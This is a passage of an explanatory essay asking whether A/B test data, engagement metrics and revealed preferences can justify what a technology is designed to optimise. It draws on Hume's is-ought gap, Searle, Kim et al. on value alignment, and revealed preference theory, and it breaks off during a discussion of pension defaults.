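# Can user data and engineering measurements justify what a technology is designed to optimise?

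## What does it mean to justify a design choice by data?

Designers of a technology have to decide what it should do well. A car engine can be designed for power or for low fuel use, and a video app for viewing time or for how viewers feel about their evening afterwards. Designers often defend these decisions with evidence such as click records, survey answers and test-bench readings. Philosophers, economists and engineers have all asked, in different terms, how much of the decision such evidence can support.

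In software, much of the evidence comes from A/B tests. A company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares what the two groups do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. According to the paper, a platform with over ten million monthly users runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 such tests a year, and each usually lasts three days to three months.

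Without random assignment, a company can mistake a correlation for an effect. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, mention that users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less, not because error messages make people loyal. When a company assigns versions by chance, heavy users land in both groups in about equal numbers, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the version itself.

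### Ends, means and reasons

A design value choice is a decision about what a technology should promote, protect or trade off. A design's objective is the quantity or goal that a team builds or tunes it to increase. Choosing an objective is a different task from finding the means to achieve it. Google once tested 41 gradations of blue on its search results pages, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that the colour changes substantially raised user engagement. With engagement as the objective, the test could show which blue was the best means of increasing it. Testing more blues would not have helped Google determine whether engagement should be the objective.

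Companies that run A/B tests try to agree on an "overall evaluation criterion", a single measure of whether a change succeeded. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) write that controlled experiments can evaluate ideas objectively provided there is agreement on that criterion. They describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Those users had to search again and clicked on more advertisements, so distinct queries per user rose by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent. Bing's executives tracked the company's progress by its share of queries and its revenue, and by those measures the bug looked like an improvement.

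Nobody at Bing concluded that search results should get worse. Kohavi and colleagues recommended judging experiments mainly by sessions per user, that is, by how often people come back, on the assumption that satisfied users return. The records from the experiment were the same before and after this change of criterion, and the verdict on them flipped. (Their grounds were commercial, it should be said: annoyed users would drift to a competitor, and each would be worth less to Bing over a lifetime.)

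Evidence can also make a company rethink what it is trying to achieve. Bing spent about two years and over $25 million on integrating social media into search, then gave up because its key metrics had not changed. But Bing held those metrics fixed while using them to judge the strategy.

Explaining or predicting a choice also differs from justifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three roles that a reason can play. A normative reason favours an action. A motivating reason is the one somebody acts on. An explanatory reason explains what somebody did, but need not have favoured the action or motivated the person. In the entry's example, a finance minister brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be her motivating reason. If she is corrupt, she may instead be motivated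 by the help the tax will give her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which would explain the tax but not justify it.

In software, for example, people may watch more of a feed because the next video starts automatically, and a team may launch the feed because its bonus depends on viewing. Someone who knew both facts could explain why people watched more and why the team launched the feed, and perhaps forecast next month's viewing figures precisely, without knowing whether the launch was a good idea.

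Facts can be reasons, and most philosophers in this field hold that normative reasons simply *are* facts, such as the fact that the tax will reduce obesity. The dispute about data is over what makes a fact count in favour of a design, and whether the evidence that establishes the fact can also show that it counts in favour. Reasons can also be outweighed by other reasons. You may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny, and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone. So "the data justify this design" may mean only that the data supply some reason for it, or that the design is right once everything has been weighed. Teams that cite data for a launch usually need the second claim.

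### Some terms

A metric is a measured quantity that people use to judge a design, as dieters use their weight to judge a diet. A proxy is a metric that stands in for something harder to measure. A tourist who picks a restaurant by the length of its queue is using a proxy for the quality of the food.

Sigerson and colleagues use the word "proxy" more narrowly, for a short-run metric that may be informative about long-run effects. Their standard problem is to predict, from seven days of data such as clicks, likes and comments, how a change will affect the number of people using the service daily six months later. Their proxies therefore stand for later use of the service. Even with a perfect forecast of that use, we would not know whether the service does its users good.

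Engagement is recorded use of a product, such as clicks, session length and return visits. A library's loan figures, for example, count how often a book was borrowed, whether or not anybody read it.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes *for that person*. For example, a nurse who takes on extra night shifts may do her patients a great deal of good while her own welfare falls. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. The usual candidates are pleasure, satisfied desires and a list of goods such as health and friendship, but the reasoning below can be stated without choosing among them.

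A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to someone based on what they chose. If a shopper chooses tea when coffee is available at the same price, an economist may say that she has revealed a preference for tea. A stated preference is one that a person reports in a survey, a rating or a hypothetical choice. The same shopper may tell an interviewer that she likes coffee better. The definitions don't settle which of these preferences, if either, is what she really wants.

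### The video app

Suppose a video app tests a new feed on a randomly chosen half of its users. Their average session has 6 videos, compared with 5 for users with the old feed. The test is large and the engineers find no fault in it. The team concludes that it should ship the new feed.

Written out in full, the reasoning might go like this:

1. Users watched more with the new feed.
2. So they prefer the new feed.
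3. So they are better off with it.
4. So users as a whole are better off with it.
5. So the app ought to be built this way.

Most teams would go from the first line to the last without writing down the lines between. Those middle lines are a reconstruction of what a team would have to say if someone asked why more viewing is a reason to ship.

Step 1 is the claim about behaviour that the feed caused a rise in the average number of videos watched per session. That average can reach 6 in many ways. Every user may watch one more video per session, or one user in ten may watch ten more while the others watch as many as before.

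Step 2 moves from what people did to what they want by treating the extra viewing as a revealed preference. This is ordinary practice in the field of recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show each user. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of evaluating these systems treats behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) says their training assumes that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users "want, need or value". Both papers criticise this practice. Wanting, needing and valuing are also different things, and step 2 makes a claim only about what people want.

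Step 3 is the claim that people's lives go better for them with the new feed, which is a stronger claim about welfare than that they want it. Some researchers do not take this step. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures the value of recommendations by the additional engagement they generate. It states that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but it makes no precise claim about welfare because the same choices could result from different mechanisms, with different implications for the viewer.

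Step 4 moves from individuals to a group. The change may leave some people worse off, so the claim must be that the gains outweigh the losses. This assumes that one person's gain can be compared with another's loss.

Step 5 is the first line with an "ought" in it, and philosophers call the suspected break at this point the is-ought gap. The step can also be read in two ways. The modest reading is that the team should ship this feed and retire the old one. The ambitious reading is that engineers should tune every later version to increase videos per session. This second reading turns the metric from evidence into an objective, and a team can adopt it without ever discussing the change.

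Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used a version of this reasoning in court in February 2026. He was testifying in Los Angeles in a case brought by a young woman who says that her early use of social media addicted her and worsened her depression. *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports his "basic assumption" that people use a thing more when it is valuable, because it is useful to them. The Daily Journal reports that he called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable, after the plaintiff's lawyer had shown jurors internal milestones in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that, in a deposition for another case, Zuckerberg said time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and that the company had focused on other metrics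 since about 2017.

His assumption goes from value to use: if a thing is valuable, people use it more. The app team's reasoning goes from use to value, and so does anyone's who reads time spent as a sign of value. The one does not follow from the other. The plaintiff's lawyer was pressing on exactly this spot when he asked whether people also tend to use a thing more if it is addictive. (Zuckerberg answered that he did not think this applied.)

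Large sums of money now depend on such arguments. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The agreement was made to end a separate trial over teenage addiction and settle the claims of 47 states, and it did not establish whether the reasoning was sound.

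A company could leave its users out of the argument and say that more viewing brings in more advertising money, and that it ought to do what brings in money. That is a different chain of reasoning, with a different "ought" at the end. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a change to the headlines of Bing's advertisements that raised revenue by 12 per cent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Even they do not justify the change by revenue alone, since a company that sought only revenue might cover its pages with advertisements. They also cite the fact that the measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. The five-step argument is the one to examine when a company says that its design is good for the people who use it.

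### An engine

The same pattern occurs when the data are engineering measurements instead of records of behaviour. Suppose a ferry operator must choose between two diesel engines. On the test bench, engine A converts 44 per cent of its fuel's energy into work at the shaft, and engine B converts 40 per cent. A therefore burns about 9 per cent less fuel for the same work (40/44 ≈ 0.91). The operator buys A "because it is the most efficient".

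The chain is shorter here:

1. Engine A gets more work out of each litre of fuel.
2. So it is the better engine.
3. So the ferry ought to have it.

No step in measuring fuel use concerns anybody's preferences, and a second engineer with the same bench would get the same result, whereas two psychologists might well disagree about what watching a sixth video means. If the doubts about the feed were only about inferring what people want, they should not apply to the engine. Yet someone still had to decide to compare the two engines by fuel use, when the operator could also have compared them by noise, price, exhaust or ease of repair.

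### Two theses about data

"Data can justify a design" may mean either of two things, and arguments about it go wrong when people switch between them.

The strong thesis is that data alone suffice. On this view, once a team knows enough about what users do, what they report and what the instruments measure, the right objective follows without any added judgement about what is worth promoting. The weak thesis is that data are necessary, so a team cannot properly justify an objective without knowing what pursuing it does to people and things.

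Almost everyone accepts the weak thesis, and online experiments give them good reason to. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were designed to improve. At Amazon, a senior vice-president opposed showing recommendations in the shopping cart, arguing that they would distract people from paying, and the engineer Greg Linden was told to stop working on the idea. He tested it anyway, and the feature won by a wide margin. Strictly, these cases are about means, since they show experts misjudging what will change a metric. But people who are this bad at guessing how a feature affects clicks are unlikely to be good at guessing how it affects someone's life, so the lesson probably applies to objectives too.

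The strong thesis is harder to find in writing. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that a company's strategy drives the choice of criterion, although they open their chapter with a line that could be read as support for the thesis, credited to Admiral Grace Hopper, that one accurate measurement is worth more than a thousand expert opinions. Participants in the workshop of Sigerson and colleagues agreed that measured effects are one of several inputs to a launch decision, which often also depends on judgements of costs and benefits that the aggregate metrics do not capture. The strong thesis is found in habit, if anywhere. A team that ships whatever wins the test, and never asks why winning that test matters, is acting as if the thesis were true.

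A defender of the new feed may grant that the argument needs a premise about values but call it trivial, because of course an app should be good for its users. This reply can look like the strong thesis, but it replaces the claim that data suffice with the claim that the missing premise is too obvious to need defending. Whether it is obvious depends on which premise the defender has in mind. "Give people what they choose", "make each person's life go better" and "do the most good in total" all sound unobjectionable, yet the same test results could support a different feed under each one.

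## Can a claim about what ought to be built follow from facts alone?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality would start by proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, then suddenly switch to claims about what ought to be. Hume wrote that an "ought" expresses a new relation, and he asked how this relation could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". A team makes much the same switch when it reports that users watched more videos with a new feed and concludes that the app ought to have that feed.

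Philosophers often take Hume to mean that an evaluative conclusion needs at least one evaluative premise. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Skipping intuitively over the is ought gap* (2012) gives the example of someone who infers that something bad is happening because a person is in pain. That inference presupposes that pain is bad, which on Hume's view no plain matter of fact entails. The thesis covers words like "bad" as well as "ought", so the video app's argument may need an evaluative premise before its last line, because "users are better off" is already an evaluative claim.

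### Hume and Moore

G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness is not a natural property. If being good were the same as being what people desire, then "People desire this, but is it good?" would be as silly a question as "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" But the first question is a sensible one to ask. Moore called it an open question and thought that every natural property would leave one like it. He called the mistake of identifying goodness with a natural property "the naturalistic fallacy".

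Hume's thesis is about which arguments are valid, while Moore's is about what goodness is. A hedonist who believes that goodness is pleasure has to reject Moore's conclusion, but she can agree with Hume, because she needs that belief as a premise to get from "viewers enjoyed the feed" to "the feed did them good". Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, points out that the logical thesis tells us little about ethics. Logic alone also can't yield a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, and this doesn't show that hedgehogs are outside the natural world.

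Writers on technology often confuse Moore's naturalistic fallacy with Hume's thesis that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be done. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, credit Moore with the term "naturalistic fallacy" but define it by a modern version of Hume's thesis. The difference matters when a designer replies that values are natural facts. If true, that would refute Moore, but it would not supply the premise that Hume said was needed to get from facts to an "ought".

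### Prior's argument and Singer's repair

Introductory philosophy classes often present Hume's thesis as a ban on every valid argument from factual premises to a normative conclusion. In that form it is false, as the logician A. N. Prior showed in 1960. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, gives one of Prior's examples:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

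A sentence of the form "P or Q" is true whenever P is true, so it follows from P, whatever Q is. If P is a fact and "P or Q" counts as normative, then a normative conclusion has followed from a fact.

If the conclusion that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot is classed as factual because its "ought" contributes nothing, we can use it as a factual premise in a second argument. We then add another premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and it follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The added premise is false, but the argument is valid and both its premises are classed as factual. The ban on deriving an "ought" from facts alone therefore fails whether the original conclusion is classed as normative or factual.

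The same trick works for the video app. The fact that users watched more with the new feed entails that either they watched more or the team ought to ship the feed. This gives the team no reason to ship it, and Singer explains why. His revised thesis is that there are "no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion". A conclusion is relevantly normative when it has substantive implications for what ought to happen in the situations that the premises describe.

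To prove the thesis, Singer pairs each way the world might be with each standard for what ought to happen. A purely factual claim rules out some states of the world but no standards. With two states and two standards, the truth of "users watched more or the team ought to ship" looks like this:

| | Standard on which the team ought to ship | Standard on which it ought not to ship |
|---|---|---|
| Users watched more | true | true |
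| Users did not watch more | true | false |

The sentence rules out only one combination, which is in the bottom row, where users did not watch more. The premise that users watched more already rules out that whole row. Both standards remain in the top row, so a team that was undecided about shipping is still undecided after the argument.

The general proof assumes a valid argument whose premises are factual and can all be true together. Because the premises are factual, any state of the world they allow can be combined with any standard. Since the argument is valid, all of these combinations also fit the conclusion. The argument therefore cannot rule out any standard for someone who accepts its premises.

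Singer also discusses an invented word, "to flurg", which means to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. If Lauren is in front of children, it follows that she ought not to flurg, but she can't learn from this which acts are flurgs. A team could similarly define "healthy engagement" as engagement that an app ought to promote. It would follow that the app ought to promote it, but the team would still have to find out whether a sixth video counts. If the team instead defined it as sessions of under an hour, they could measure it, but it would no longer follow from the definition that the app ought to promote it.

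The proof covers only deductive arguments. Quintelier and Zijlstra (2014), in *Is/ought arguments in cognitive sciences*, contrast these with defeasible inferences, which new information can overturn. A doctor who infers measles from a rash is often right, although her conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Perhaps a team can infer in the same way that it *probably* ought to ship. Magnus and a co-author compare the is-ought gap to the problem of induction, which doesn't stop scientists from drawing conclusions that go beyond their data.

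But a defeasible inference depends on a rule about what counts as evidence for what, and not every rule is acceptable. As Singer remarks, one could write down a non-deductive logic that permits the step from "snow is white" to "Rachel ought to donate to charity". The doctor can check her rule against later blood tests. To check its rule, a team that assumes "more viewing usually means a feed worth shipping" would need an independent way to tell which feeds were worth shipping, and that requires a view about what makes a feed worth having.

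### Searle's promise

Singer's proof assumes that a purely factual claim is compatible with every standard. John Searle had argued decades earlier that some facts are not. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts from something a man said:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So he promised Smith the money.
3. So he took on an obligation to pay it.
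4. So he has that obligation.
5. So he ought to pay.

Searle connects these steps with facts about English and with definitions. Anyone who says those words in the right circumstances (awake, serious, not acting in a play) has made a promise. To promise, by definition, is to take on an obligation. Other things being equal, someone who takes on an obligation has it and ought to do what it requires. Searle claims that none of these additions is a moral premise. He also stresses that Jones ought to pay regardless of what he wants.

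Critics soon objected that "other things being equal" hides a moral judgement. Pigden gives the example of a relative whom only the money Jones promised can save from destitution. Saying that other things are equal implies that no duty like helping this relative outweighs the promise. Searle replied that the condition holds whenever nobody in fact has a reason to the contrary. He added that the phrase could move into the conclusion, which would then read "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden accepts that this is still a substantive moral claim, so the objection doesn't defeat the derivation.

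Pigden thinks that another objection, which goes back to the philosopher R. M. Hare, is stronger. When Magnus Carlsen puts Viswanathan Anand in check, it follows that, *according to the rules of chess*, Anand ought to deal with the check. Pigden argues that, according to the rules of promising, Jones likewise ought to pay, but that this leaves open whether he ought to follow those rules. Searle had separated the question of whether to have the institution of promising from questions that arise inside it, and he held that anyone who calls what Jones said a promise has already granted that Jones ought to keep it. Pigden seems to be right, because someone can fully understand duelling, and know that its rules require a gentleman who is challenged to fight, without believing that he ought to.

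Even if Searle's argument succeeds completely, it doesn't support the case for the video app's new feed. Saying "I promise" counts as taking on an obligation, but watching a sixth video doesn't count as any similar act. If a company promised its users a chronological feed, it may owe them one because of that promise, not because of what they clicked. If a company has a rule that the version with the higher metric ships, its engineers ought to ship the new feed in the same sense that Anand ought to deal with the check, but the rule doesn't establish whether the company ought to have it.

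### If goodness is a natural fact

Many philosophers think that Moore's open question argument proves less than he believed. Before anyone knew the chemistry, a competent speaker could ask "This is water, but is it H₂O?", and the question was open even though water was H₂O. Two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property, so goodness might turn out to be a natural property even though dictionaries don't define it as one.

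The Cornell realists, a group of philosophers including Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink, hold a view of this kind. They think we find out about goodness much as we find out about health, by seeing what it explains and revising our ideas as we learn more. Peter Railton identifies what is good for a person, roughly, with what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed about herself and her situation and reasoned without error.

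If some such view is right, records of what people do can be evidence of what is good for them, just as symptoms are evidence of an illness. This helps the defender of data, who must still say which natural property goodness is and argue for that answer. Chemists could point to experiments that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and anyone who claims that a good feed is one users prefer needs a comparable argument.

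Some cases count against identifying what is good for a person with what he prefers. A thirsty man may prefer the glass on the left because he believes it holds water, when it holds bleach that would harm him. Railton's account handles this case correctly, since the man would not want the bleach if he had full information. But a designer who adopts that account needs evidence of what users would want with full information, which a log of session lengths doesn't provide. A designer who identifies goodness with pleasure needs evidence of how people felt. Naturalists disagree about which identity is correct, and each candidate requires different data, so the designer can't use the data to avoid choosing between them. Even the correct identity would not be enough to justify shipping a product, since what is good for one user may do too much harm to someone else.

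### Learning values by watching people

In artificial intelligence the strong thesis about data has a close relative. "Value alignment" is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, and one approach is to have the system infer those values from human behaviour. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker argued in a series of papers that observation alone cannot supply ethical principles. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point to a double meaning in the word "values". It can refer to what people in fact value, which researchers can study by watching them, or to ethical principles, which they can't learn in that way. Their example of the error has one premise:

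- Few people are honest.
- Therefore, dishonesty is ethical.

They object that the conclusion doesn't follow from the facts, whether or not it is true. The obvious repair is to add a premise that links the facts to the "ought", which philosophers call a bridge principle. Kim and colleagues consider a very general one, that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values. With that premise, the inference from observation to design becomes valid.

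Kim and colleagues reject the premise, on somewhat different grounds in each paper. In 2019 they called it unacceptable on its face. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery and approved of it. Engineers can keep bad examples away from the machine, but then the machine's ethics come from the engineers' choice of examples. Two other researchers had built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, and Kim and colleagues remark that it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street.

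The 2018 paper instead argues that the premise defeats itself, because people do not want to have the values they observe in others. A machine that copied us faithfully would presumably also copy our wish that it not do so. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) grant that the premise would close the logical gap, but reply that the same problem arises for the premise itself, since one can ask what facts justify the claim that machines ought to imitate our behaviour.

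The counterexamples about cheating and slavery are the best of these objections. The 2021 question is one that anybody can put to any first premise, and it applies equally to the principles that Kim and colleagues prefer. They base these on the idea that a reason which justifies an act for one person justifies it for everyone in the same position, and they say openly that they are not trying to defend the particular principles in that paper. So the question shows that a bridge principle needs a defence, which is some way short of showing that it can't have one. (Critics have brought a similar charge against value sensitive design, a method for building the values of affected people into a technology.)

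A bridge principle can also be false even when it makes an argument valid. In the 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues reconstruct a proposal for deciding what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. The proposal converts many people's rankings of the options into points, and its bridge principle is that the option with the most points is the right one. They give a counterexample from 1838, when Pennsylvania legislators voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote.

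Kim and colleagues still use observation to help establish whether a plan passes the test set by an ethical principle. For example, an ambulance might use its siren on every trip, emergency or not, because the siren gets it there sooner. Their principle requires that this reason would still hold if all ambulances did the same. A survey could investigate whether other drivers would then start to ignore sirens.

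### A narrower bridge principle

Cheating and slavery are things people do to others, so a defender of user data can retreat to the more modest principle that, other things being equal, a designer ought to let people have what they knowingly choose in matters that mainly concern themselves. This principle supports providing large type or subtitles to people who want them, without implying that anyone ought to copy a racist.

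There are two good arguments for the modest principle that designers should respect users' choices. People usually know more about their own circumstances than a designer does, so their choices are likely to suit them. And even when they choose badly, they are entitled to decide how to use their own time. Kim and colleagues' principle of autonomy supports the second argument. It forbids interfering with another person's ethical plans without informed consent, on the ground that anyone who does so endorses being treated the same way by others with similar reasons. The modest principle also doesn't presuppose any theory of what makes a life go well, which makes it attractive to a company with millions of users who disagree about that.

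But it supports less than the video app's team would like. The company assigned the new feed to users in the A/B test at random. Those users chose to watch another video once they had the feed, but they didn't choose the feed itself. A principle about respecting choices would better support offering both feeds, explaining the difference and letting users pick.

Respecting a person's choice can mean stopping them. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a man steps into the road to reach a bus stop, and a bystander drags him out of the path of a car he hasn't seen. The bystander has used force but hasn't violated the man's autonomy, because the man planned to cross only if no car was coming. Suppose a viewer means to watch one video and go to bed unless something important comes up. Starting the next video automatically is not obviously consistent with her plan, even if she stays and watches.

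Applying the principle also takes evidence that its conditions are met. A designer has to know whether users understood what they were choosing, whether they had real alternatives, and whether their choice harms anyone else. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown that even working out what somebody was aiming at requires assumptions that cannot be drawn from behaviour. This is still about the best bridge principle available for user data, but it is a value judgement, and someone who thinks that designers should protect people from their own bad choices will reject it.

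### "Ought", given a goal

Data alone can come close to establishing one kind of "ought". Suppose the team says, "If we want longer sessions, we ought to ship the new feed." If this is a claim about means, a large, sound experiment can show that it is true, just as Google's test could show which blue increased engagement most.

An "ought" that depends on a goal doesn't become unconditional just because someone has that goal. If a man wants to poison his uncle, then given that goal he ought to use arsenic instead of salt. But it doesn't follow that he ought to use arsenic, even if he does want to poison his uncle and the data on arsenic are excellent. Likewise, data can show that a feed serves some goal G, but this justifies the feed only if the team has good reason to pursue G. Even then, the feed may be unjustified because it does too much damage to something else or because there is a less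 harmful way to achieve G.

Some objects have such a familiar purpose that we forget we are assuming it when we judge them. Vallicella's *After MacIntyre* discusses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that this watch is inaccurate, so it is a bad watch. Vallicella notes that this moves from a fact to a value judgment only with the unstated premise that every inaccurate watch is a bad watch. Hardly anyone would dispute that premise, because people agree on what watches are for. They agree much less on what a video feed is for. Some viewers want to learn something, some want to pass twenty minutes on a train, and the company wants to sell advertisements. The argument "This feed produces short sessions, so it is a bad feed" has the same form, but many people would deny its premise that every feed with short sessions is a bad feed.

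Data can also undermine a goal that is a means to another goal, as Bing's metrics did with social search. If a team wants longer sessions because it believes they leave viewers more satisfied, a good survey may show that they don't, but this counts against longer sessions only because the team already cares about satisfaction. The team could then ask whether satisfaction matters for the sake of something else, such as health or friendship, and test whether it leads to that. Eventually the team will reach something it wants for its own sake, and an experiment on its effects won't settle whether it is worth wanting.

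## Do people's choices show what they prefer?

The video app's team inferred that users preferred the new feed because they watched more with it. Economists have studied this kind of inference since 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson published the paper that began revealed preference theory. At the time, economists explained what people bought by the utility, or satisfaction, they got from it, but utility seemed impossible to measure. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson wanted to derive the theory of consumer demand without utility, using only conditions on observable choices.

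### The weak axiom and Afriat's theorem

Economists now call Samuelson's main condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who chooses one option when another is available must not choose the second when the first is available. A looser version allows for ties. Samuelson had shoppers in mind, so an option was available if the shopper could afford it.

Suppose a feed shows Ana a cookery video and a football clip, and she picks the cookery video. An hour later it shows her the same two items and a news report, and she picks the football clip. She could have picked the cookery video or the football clip both times, so she has revealed a preference for cookery over football and for football over cookery, which violates the axiom. Picking the news report the second time would not have violated it, since she might like news best.

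A person can satisfy the weak axiom and still have no consistent ranking:

| Items on the screen | Ana's pick |
|---|---|
| Cookery, football | Cookery |
| Football, news | Football |
| News, cookery | News |

No pair of items appears on two screens, so no choice here directly reverses another. But we can't score the items so that Ana always picks the higher-scoring one, because cookery would have to score more than football, football more than news, and news more than cookery. Economists therefore added a stronger axiom that rules out such cycles, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that the conditions on choice then had the same implications for demand as the older theory of utility.

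Researchers observe only a finite list of choices, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat proved which lists of purchases a utility function can represent. Say that a shopper reveals a preference for basket A over basket B if she buys A when B costs no more, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from A to B. Afriat's condition is that if she reveals a preference for A over B, she never buys B on a day when A is cheaper. Her purchases meet this condition if and only if there is a utility function that rises with the amount of each good and that each purchase maximises within that day's budget.

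For example, suppose coffee costs £1 a bag and tea £2. A shopper spends £5 on one bag of coffee and two of tea, although two of coffee and one of tea would have cost £4. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £5 on two bags of coffee and one of tea, although last week's basket would have cost £4. Each week she bought one basket when the other was cheaper, so her purchases fail the test. For choices made on a screen, where nothing has a price, the corresponding test requires that the choices contain no cycles.

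### A score is not a motive

Ben picks cookery over football, football over news, and cookery over news. An economist can represent his choices by scoring the items 3, 2 and 1. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would represent them equally well, so the size of the gaps between the scores has no meaning here.

The scores also leave out why Ben chooses as he does. He may enjoy cookery videos, or tap whichever thumbnail is brightest, or have a small child on his lap who likes watching cakes. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that utility in this theory is not a special good that people try to accumulate. He adds that people who consistently sought their own pain and suffering could satisfy the axioms as easily as people who pursued their own interests. A utility function that fits Ben's record shows that his choices are orderly enough to summarise this way.

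For a feed, even a finding that someone's choices are consistent is weak. Choices can conflict only if some of the same options come up again, and most feeds rarely show the same person the same few videos twice. A log of a thousand clicks on a thousand different screens may pass every consistency test because none of the choices in it could have conflicted.

### The last apple

The Indian economist Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that people often choose as they do because of moral rules or social conventions, so a choice need not show which outcome the chooser would like best. He later questioned whether the axioms test for consistency. In his example, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it but politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

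A guest who can take the only apple left or nothing takes nothing. When somebody adds a second apple, she takes the one she had just passed up. Her choices violate the weak axiom in the same way as Ana's switch from cookery to football, but she isn't confused. She likes apples but doesn't take the last one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

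A menu can also convey information. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. He may reasonably take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak. Ana's switch may have a similar explanation. If the news report was about a surprise result in that evening's match, its headline gave her a new reason to watch the football clip.

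The usual reply is that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options when described more finely, so the guest never reversed herself. She would surely describe them that way too. But an analyst needs to know something about table manners to do so, and that knowledge didn't come from the record of what she took.

It is also unclear how finely an analyst should distinguish between options. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, imagines someone who picks an apple over a banana. She may prefer apples, or prefer them only on Monday afternoons in Paris, or want to leave the banana for somebody else, or like to take the thing on the left. If the analyst allows for every such possibility, the same option never appears in two different choices, and the method of inferring preferences from choices fails. Economists usually avoid this by assuming that people care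 only about the goods they end up with, but Schwarz objects that real people care about other things as well. An analyst who counts a video as the same option whatever else is on the screen makes a similar assumption.

### What the chooser believes

Hausman raises a different objection, that a choice depends on the chooser's beliefs and options as well as her preferences. In an example he takes from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to its rival, Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. An observer who didn't know about Tony's belief would conclude from their choices that both men have the same preference.

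A misleading headline puts readers in Tony's position. Suppose someone with a flight that evening sees the headline "Airport closes after storm", clicks on it, and finds an article about a storm in 1987. The platform records a click on that article, although she wanted news about her flight. If she leaves after four seconds, the platform may infer that she was disappointed, but that inference relies on a guess about what she expected to find.

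Items that a feed never showed are a simpler problem. In revealed preference theory, choosing one thing reveals a preference over another only if the other was available. Someone who watches football every evening on a feed that offers only football has revealed no preference between football and chess. It is less clear whether a chess video counts as available if it was three hundred places down the feed, where the viewer could in principle have reached it.

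People also have preferences about things that no individual gets to choose. Hausman's example is voting, where a voter chooses how to mark a ballot but not who wins. Similarly, a user may want strangers on a platform to be less rude to each other, but no button does that, so her clicks can't show how much she wants it.

### A default that few employees changed

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. For example, many apps start the next video automatically unless the user changes a setting. If nine in ten users leave the setting alone, that doesn't necessarily mean nine in ten like it. A field study of pensions provides good evidence against inferring what people like from the defaults they keep.

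Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that offered its staff a 401(k) plan, a retirement savings account that an employer runs and pays into. At first, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. From 1 April 1998 the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they declined. It put 3 per cent of their pay into a money market fund, a cautious investment, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time.

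On the same day, the company dropped a rule that made employees wait a year before joining. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of the two changes, so Madrian and Shea compared the new employees with people hired during the previous twelve months. Both groups could now join without waiting, and the company matched contributions only after an employee had worked there for a year, but the earlier group still had to sign up. Employees weren't randomly assigned to the groups, although the two groups were similar in age when hired.

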